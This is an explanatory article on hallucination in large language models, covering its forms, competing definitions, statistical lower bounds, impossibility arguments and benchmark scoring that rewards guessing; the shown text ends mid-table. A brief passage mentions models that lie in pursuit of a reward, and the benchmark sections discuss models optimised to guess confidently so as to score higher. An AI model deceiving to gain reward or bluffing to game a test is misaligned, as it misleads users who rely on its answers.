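# Hallucination in large language models: invented facts, fabricated citations, logical inconsistency and confused entities

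## What hallucination means and how its four forms differ

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A hallucination is output that seems plausible but is false, unsupported or inconsistent. The word covers invented dates, references to books that nobody wrote, conclusions that contradict their premises, and biographies that merge two people. These errors arise in different ways, and a check that catches one can easily miss another.

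### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, short chunks that are often smaller than a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. No step in this loop checks whether the text is true. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* states that the model "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts".

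The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Its knowledge ends at a cutoff date, when the developers stopped collecting text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that people or automatic graders prefer.

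Many products add retrieval, in which the system searches the web or a document store when the user asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The model still writes by prediction, but it has better material to continue from. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) credit retrieval with large reductions in factual errors, but add that a model can still misread a good passage or fail to resolve a conflict between the passage and what it learned in training.

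Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% should be correct. Kalai and Nachum's 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that uses rewards) made it less so. Readers can't infer much about a single answer from a model's calibration, because the model can state a 30% guess as flatly as a near-certainty.

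Abstention means declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A model that abstained would have said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the letters.

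### One question, four wrong answers

The shortest definition of hallucination is "false information that a language model outputs", from Horokh and Rizzo's lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026). It is easy to remember but leaves out how confidently the model answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the prevailing tests for giving the same mark to a model that is wrong with high confidence and one that is wrong but expresses suitable doubt. The difference matters greatly to the person relying on the answer, so the definition above requires the output to seem sound.

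An invented example shows how the four forms differ. Suppose an engineer named Marta Oldenkamp designed a canal lock in the town of Veldhaven. Construction began in 1926 and the lock opened in 1931, as the town's annual report for that year records. Her cousin Maarten Oldenkamp designed a bridge there, which opened in 1924. A user asks when Marta Oldenkamp's lock opened.

| Form | Wrong answer | What went wrong |
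| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual confabulation | "It opened on 14 May 1934." | The model had learned no date and produced a specific one to fill the gap. |
| Citation fabrication | "It opened in 1931 (P. Reinders, *Locks of the Lower Delta*, 1958, p. 112)." | The year is right, but the book does not exist. |
| Logical inconsistency | "Building began in 1926 and took five years, so it opened in 1929." | The three statements cannot all be true. |
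| Entity confusion | "It opened in 1924." | The year belongs to Maarten's bridge. |

"1934" and "1924" look like the same kind of mistake, and only someone who knows about the bridge can tell them apart. The second is more likely to mislead, because a hasty search for "Oldenkamp, Veldhaven, 1924" will turn up a real opening ceremony. The answer with the false reference would pass any check of the year alone. A reader can catch the faulty sum without an outside source by adding five to 1926.

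Fabricating a citation is similar to misusing a source, which means citing a real document for a claim it doesn't support. The model would have misused a source if it had cited the town's real annual report for a building cost that the report never mentions.

The forms can overlap. If a model credits a real author with another author's paper, the error is entity confusion, because the model has attached a real paper to the wrong person. It is also a fabricated citation, because no catalogue lists that author with that title. Researchers who look up only the title would accept the reference, while those who check the whole reference would reject it. Counts of the two errors therefore depend partly on how researchers check.

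A published example also fits two of the forms. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), shows an answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league. The answer begins with Adam Silver, who holds the post, but then refers to "Stern", his predecessor. The survey fairly classes this as self-contradiction, but the contradiction came from swapping two people who had held the same job. Another example is an answer that names Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal. Zhang and colleagues class it as a conflict with fact, but Urraca was the king's wife, so entity confusion seems at least as good a description.

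### The two standard divisions

Researchers mostly classify hallucinations in two other ways, both dating from when models did narrower tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the term was first used in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summarisation then widened it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. This led to the division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source but may be true.

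Chatbots often answer without a source document, so the meaning shifted. For Kalai and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. Their intrinsic example is the question "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" The question contains the evidence, but the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. In their extrinsic example, three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

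The meaning of "intrinsic hallucination" is still not settled. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) uses a third meaning, describing intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency. A low reported rate of intrinsic hallucination is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three meanings the researchers used.

The second division separates factuality from faithfulness. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a factuality hallucination as one that conflicts with knowledge about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination as one that departs from what the user supplied. The two criteria can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply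 is true of the world but unfaithful to the text, so a specialist in summarising might mark it as a hallucination and a specialist in question answering might not. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) draws a stricter distinction, treating factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. Judging factuality requires an outside authority, but judging hallucination requires only comparing the response with the evidence the model should have used.

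The four forms only partly match the categories in either scheme. Factual confabulation fits most clearly, as an extrinsic hallucination and a failure of factuality. A fabricated citation usually belongs in the same categories, but misusing a source the model was given is a failure of faithfulness. Entity confusion can be intrinsic or extrinsic. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of a text about a friend named Hill and the model wrote "Lucas", which is an intrinsic error. A wrong birthplace recalled from training would be extrinsic. Logical inconsistency fits worst, because two statements can contradict each other regardless of the source or the facts. Zhang and colleagues use a separate class, "context-conflicting", for output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier.

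Liu and colleagues propose one definition of hallucination to cover all of these cases. They argue that judging whether an output is hallucinated depends on three choices that researchers often leave unstated. The reference world *W* is the source of truth, such as a document, a database, the real world or the state of a chessboard. The view *V* is the part of *W* available to the model. The conflict policy *P* sets which source takes precedence when two conflict. An evaluator then splits the output *y* into separate claims *c* and, given the input *x*, assigns each one a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one claim.

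Their Freedonia example shows how these choices affect what counts as a hallucination. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and retrieval returns a page explaining that it is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that it lies on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. They mark the first two claims as false and the third as unknown, so the third alone would not make the answer a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat all unverifiable content as hallucination, though they acknowledge that others disagree. The same answer could therefore have two errors or three, depending on the definition.

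Liu and colleagues' definition leaves unclear whether bluffing counts as hallucination. They want to reserve the word for a wrong internal picture of the world, and they list separately the case of a model that registers its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. However, their formula depends only on the claims in the output, so a false bluff counts like any other false claim. Elsewhere they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfidence. An evaluator who sees only the text can seldom tell a bluff from a mistaken internal picture.

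### Neighbouring errors

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. A model that invents a date to fill a gap in its knowledge is not lying, because it has no contrary belief about the date. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* accordingly separates hallucination from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, which it treats as a different mechanism with a similar symptom.

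The same paper separates out errors that a model has learned from its training text, such as common misconceptions. The test is to repeat the question. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), under identical instructions. The paper calls such answers arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details like the random seed, whereas a learned misconception stays the same each time. Broad definitions of hallucination still include learned misconceptions, because the output is false and confident. A common alternative definition, which Kalai and colleagues mention, requires output without grounding in the training data or the prompt, so it would exclude a faithfully copied mistake. Under either definition, better data helps against a misconception, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for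 a source or an abstention.

Outdated information differs from invented information because it was once true. For example, a model whose training text ends in March may still name a minister who resigned in June. Retrieving a current page is often enough to correct the error. Some taxonomies nevertheless list outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, so hallucination counts based on them will be higher.

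Requested fiction is the simplest case. A user who asks for a story about a lock at Veldhaven wants made-up details, and the model doesn't present them as fact. Those details become a problem if the model later uses them to answer a factual question.

### The dispute over the word

The word "hallucination" has the advantage of being widely used. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes that Cambridge Dictionary made it a word of the year, and Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to try to replace it. The objection to the word is that hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Kalai and colleagues use the word but point out that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

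The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the term "confabulation" for its guidance on the risks of generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024). The guidance defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements. According to a footnote, some commenters objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. The same objection arguably applies to "confabulation", which in psychiatry and neurology means filling gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive.

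The case for "confabulation" rests on that likeness. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more exact metaphor would help researchers and the public understand these systems. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* says that patient and model both fill gaps and keep the account coherent, but that the likeness is only in outward behaviour because the model has no episodic memory that could fail. A practical difficulty is that "confabulation" also has a narrower technical sense. The sotorasib paper reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it in much the same way. NIST's definition is nearly as broad as that of "hallucination". Factual confabulation, the invention of a specific fact to fill a gap, is closer to the narrow sense.

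The third candidate is "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints a passage in which Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, but he misrepresents what he is up to. In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow applied the term to ChatGPT, arguing that chatbots merely predict the next word and so are indifferent to truth. They argued that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that tries to represent the world and misperceives it. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *ChatGPT is not bullshit* replies that the charge misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology, and stresses that Frankfurt's project was moral.

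The label "bullshit" is also less useful for counting errors, because Frankfurt held that bullshit need not be false. It therefore fits a chatbot's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. The calibration results complicate the claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth. GPT-4's base model gave higher probabilities to answers that were more often right, at least on multiple-choice questions. Its probabilities therefore carry some information about which of its answers to doubt, although this is not a concern for truth in Frankfurt's sense.

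## Factual confabulation and its statistical causes

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?", and all three invented an answer. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek had the right initials. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although no word in that name begins with B and a privately held fund would not be listed. PGGB actually stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but probably few texts spell the abbreviation out.

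These are factual confabulations because each model lacked the fact and made up a specific answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue in the same 2026 paper that pretraining pushes models towards such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof uses an easier task, judging whether a finished text is valid.

### From judging texts to generating them

A set of plausible texts consists of valid texts *V* and errors *E*, and the training data are assumed to contain only valid texts. The model's error rate is the probability that it generates a text in *E*. In the judging task, which the paper calls "is-it-valid", a classifier has to label each example "valid" or "error". Half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

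Any language model can act as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. The theorem is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from two counts. When the classifier wrongly accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging examples, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. When the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts, their share of the training distribution is twice their share of the judging examples. A calibrated model must put about as much total probability on all the texts the classifier rejects as the training distribution does. Only a little of that probability can fall on valid texts, because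 there are at most |*V*| of them and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must fall on errors.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The term δ measures miscalibration at the threshold as the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted texts and the total the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because it equals the steepness of the training loss as the probabilities of all accepted texts are scaled up or down together. If the loss still sloped there, a simple rescaling would improve the model, so training would not have reached a minimum. This is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

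We can check the bound using the invented engineer Marta Oldenkamp. Suppose the only texts are 365 statements, each giving her a different birthday, and the model has never seen the true one. It assigns each statement a probability of 1/365. This is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all 365 statements, including the true one. It gets every error example right and every valid example wrong, for a misclassification rate of one half. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

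### The singleton bound

Real models have seen many facts, so applying the bound requires estimating how much they have not seen. Alan Turing devised a way to do this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and eight of them are the only specimens of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 8%. If you set one butterfly aside, its species is missing from the other 99 exactly when it was the only specimen, so the share of such butterflies estimates how often a new catch belongs to a new species. The supplement to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a guarantee, taken from earlier work, that 10,000 independent samples put the estimate within about six percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time.

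Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer theorem adds prompts and abstention. Each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers, independently of every other prompt. The training data contain either that answer or an abstention. The singleton rate is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples *N* rather than the number of distinct facts. If Einstein's birthday appears eight times and two other birthdays appear once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, although two of the three birthdays are singletons.

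The central step of the proof is that training cannot depend on answers that were not in the data. One can therefore imagine that chance fixes those answers only after training has ended, and no classifier can then beat a coin flip on them. The misclassification rate is at least about half of the unseen probability, and doubling it gives the whole. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

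The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in a finite sample. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint and the 2026 version use the same constants. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration, the bound varies with the amount of data as follows.

| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound on error rate |
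| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.903 | below zero |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.180 |

With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and so rules nothing out. This is because the proof is loose, since Turing's estimate is still fairly accurate at that size. With 100 million examples, the model must err on at least about 18% of responses, counting abstentions as responses.

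A calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than this lower bound. The supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen prompts, it abstains as often as the training data would and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate in the 100-million-example case is at most about 0.201. For national capitals, which training data repeat constantly, the singleton rate is near zero, so the bound does not imply any errors, and models rarely make them.

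### The premises of the argument

The argument assumes a calibrated model, arbitrary facts and a finite amount of data. Each assumption is open to challenge.

The assumption of calibration fits base models best. Reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less calibrated, so δ may be large for the chatbots people use, which would make the bound weak. The bound explains why a base model would invent a meaning for PGGB, but Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of such inventions in finished chatbots largely to scoring rules that reward guessing.

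Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone does not remove the errors. The result rests on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Their framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data contains it. If a model trained on Wikipedia drew a correct conclusion from two articles, that would count as a hallucination unless some article stated the conclusion. This hardly matters for facts such as birthdays, but it makes the result much too pessimistic for reasoning.

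The second premise, that facts are arbitrary, applies to things a model must have read, not to things it can work out. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. No rule implies that *The Shining* was published in 1977, but a model can get 2.345754 < 8.754 right without having seen it. Many facts are only partly arbitrary. For example, the initials PGGB limit what the name can be, and a waterway lock's opening date must come after its construction begins.

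Such clues weaken the bound, although the birthday example does not show this. The term 2/min|*E*| depends on the prompt with the fewest plausible wrong answers. If that prompt has ten, the term is 0.2, which cancels a singleton rate of 0.20. A single yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, raises the term to 2. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

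Uzunoglu and colleagues replace the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely with a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. When a model asserts candidates from the frontier, the true ones are discoveries and the false ones are hallucinations. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will make on average one discovery for every hallucination. If the chance is one in five, it will make one for every four. Because both come from statements the data don't settle, a model that never makes unsupported statements will also miss the discoveries.

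More data may not remedy the third premise, because a larger corpus also brings in new obituaries and meeting minutes, each with its own singletons. Even complete data might not be enough. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a closed world in which every true fact is in the training data and anything else counts as false. The only constraint is memory. The model must recognise whether a given statement is one of its stored facts. This is similar to the task of a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that recognises every stored item but also accepts some it never stored.

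Guo and Li prove how much memory the task needs when facts are a tiny fraction of plausible statements. The minimum per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the scores for facts and the scores for non-facts. For a filter that recognises every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of non-facts, this is log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Accepting 1% of non-facts requires 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% requires about 10. No fixed number of bits reduces ε to zero. With 364 wrong dates for each person, a 1% rate leaves three or four wrong birthdays per person that the filter accepts along with the true one.

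The theorem also predicts what the errors look like. When training penalises errors by log-loss, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact high confidence, and to give each non-fact either zero or the same high confidence as a fact. Forgetting some facts, or being mildly unsure about everything, uses memory less efficiently. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in fine-tuned language models tested on synthetic identifiers and real book ISBNs. This account explains why confabulations so often sound certain, and why retrieval helps, since facts kept in a document store don't have to be stored in the model. Its weak point is the assumption that memory is limited, because a modern model has billions of parameters and nobody knows how many bits it uses to store facts such as birthdays. Guo and Li argue that the number is far smaller than the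 parameter count suggests, because language and reasoning also use that capacity.

### Experiments on the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how singleton rate, calibration and hallucination are related. They trained bigram models on samples of 10,000 film facts and varied how often facts repeated. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and the models predicted each item from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

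Errors rose with the singleton rate, as predicted, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. An error rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is consistent with the bound only if miscalibration was about 50% or more. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, but they used the bound as a guide and did not test it strictly. Part of the rise in errors may also come from the crudeness of the models. A bigram model can no longer use the film's title when it generates the year, and data with more distinct facts give it more ways to combine them wrongly.

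They then fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. In the smallest, T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, deliberately making the model overconfident about them. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

The headline 40% figure may not apply to chatbots. The same late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, which has the decoder-only design used in most current chatbots. Repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. The test was also less independent than it might have been, because the listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be the people who proved the original theorem.

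Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the singleton rate in steps from 0 to 100%. For gpt-oss-20b, they also tested materials held back from the same database snapshot. Both correct new formulas and hallucinations became more common as the singleton rate rose. On materials that entered the database later, both models made more correct proposals at higher singleton rates. That relationship disappeared when they trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times in the second stage of training. This repetition also made calibration worse at high singleton rates.

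Two of the researchers' choices limit the comparison with the theorem. They defined a "singleton" as a combination of chemical elements that appeared once, which is broader than a single fact. They also counted only exact matches as correct, so a different material that met the requirements would have counted as a failure. Together the two studies are good evidence that rare facts increase hallucination. Neither measured the singleton rate of a commercial chatbot's pretraining data, so the 18% from the worked example is not a forecast for any product.

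### Poor models and copied falsehoods

A model can also make false statements about facts that appear many times in its training data, if it represents those facts badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both. If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and both openings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on. Modern models use far more context but still have weaknesses of this kind, such as trouble counting letters when they process text in tokens.

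Invented references are harder for the singleton account to explain. Authors publicise their work, so a typical title appears on web pages, on CVs and in other papers. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The theorem sets only a minimum hallucination rate, so this does not contradict it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, and remark that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles, but they do not test this explanation.

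The preprint lists two further causes. Some questions take too much computation to answer, such as a request to decrypt a message without the key. Others differ from anything common in the training data. For example, a model trained on many copies of a riddle may incorrectly answer a less common variation, such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?"

Falsehoods in the training data are a separate cause. The theorems assume error-free data, so errors copied from the data add to the minimum that the theorems set. Kalai and colleagues do not treat copying formally, since it is plain that a model fitted to false text will reproduce some of it. They cite studies in which models did so.

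Repetition in training data protects against confabulation when the repeated claim is true, but it also entrenches myths. Deliberately repeating training examples would presumably entrench any false ones among them. Post-training has reduced some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can find and correct these because they are well known, which is much harder to do for an obscure wrong date that appears on only one web page.

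### The dispute over inevitability

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli made the best-known claim that hallucination can never be eliminated, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Their argument rests on the theory of computation, not on rare facts. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues give a recent version in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They list every computable model and every possible question, then define a "truth" that disagrees with the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once, regardless of its design or training.

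Mohsin and colleagues add an argument from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a model that always answered made only finitely many mistakes on this problem, a programmer could correct them with a table of exceptions. The corrected model would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. They conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

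Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could use a question-and-answer database and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates. It would answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, do calculations such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. The singleton bound doesn't apply to this system because it is badly calibrated as a model of language.

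Much of the disagreement is about whether abstaining counts as failing. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating", and treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. Under that rule no system can succeed. If hallucination instead means false output presented as sound, a refusal is not a hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues are right. The impossibility proofs then show only that no system can answer everything correctly, which is a weaker and less surprising claim.

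The proofs also establish little about how often errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every computable model will err on infinitely many inputs for some definition of the truth. But they prove that the probability of meeting such an input can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For instance, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million words, but people very rarely ask one.

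Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practical failures must come from the data or the algorithm. That seems right for PGGB, since a lookup table could store its meaning. *Hallucination is Inevitable* acknowledges that it does not cover errors on problems a model can compute. But the positive theorem assumes nothing about the structure of the truth, so "enough" data may mean examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask.

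A system can avoid hallucination by always abstaining, but then it answers no questions. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, identifies a limit on how many formal questions a system can answer without error. If a mathematical theory is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program that always responds can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but it would run forever on statements that the theory neither proves nor refutes. The limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

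That barrier does not apply to birthdays and abbreviations, because a finite table could hold all the answers. Abstention there has the drawback that Guo and Li describe. A model with limited memory cannot cleanly separate stored facts from statements that resemble them, so a stricter threshold for answering also makes it refuse some questions it would have answered correctly.

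## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would not have invented a meaning for PGGB. But most tests of language models score that answer the same as a wrong one, so a developer who trains a model to say "I don't know" can expect its scores to fall.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best strategy. An answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and at least one answer must have a probability above zero, because the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is correct. Giving that answer beats abstaining, even if it is unlikely to be right. For example, a model asked for a birthday it has never seen earns 1/365 of a point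 on average by guessing a random date.

A penalty for errors can make abstaining better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in an answer, giving it earns an average of 0.6 points under plain accuracy scoring. With a 3-point penalty for errors, the average falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model would do better to abstain.

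Guessing and abstaining are equally good when *p* = (1 − *p*)*L*. To set this break-even point at a confidence of *t*, a tester needs a penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Answer only above this confidence | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 60% answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%. A tester can create the same incentive with a reward by giving 0 for an error and the threshold, *t*, for an abstention. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

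No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common plain accuracy scoring is. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for example, tests models on fixing real software faults, and a model gets the same mark for a broken fix as for admitting uncertainty.

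The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

The survey covered headline leaderboards, but other tests reward models for admitting they don't know. In one question from a well-known test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model has to answer who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

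Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and the newer GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank first. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of them. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

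Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Before this instruction, GPT-5-mini had been right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Answering nearly all the rest added only about one correct answer for every eleven extra attempts. It had therefore mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly, but scoring by accuracy alone had penalized it for doing so.

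### Stating the penalty in the question

Human exams often penalise wrong answers, and students know the rule before they start. Benchmarks for language models have usually applied any penalty during scoring without stating it in the prompt, so the model cannot adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt.

The researchers tested the idea in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination, in which a model answers the question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model abstains. The researchers ran each model with and without the check, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then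 with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

The table gives the average score per question without the check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, penalty 0 | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
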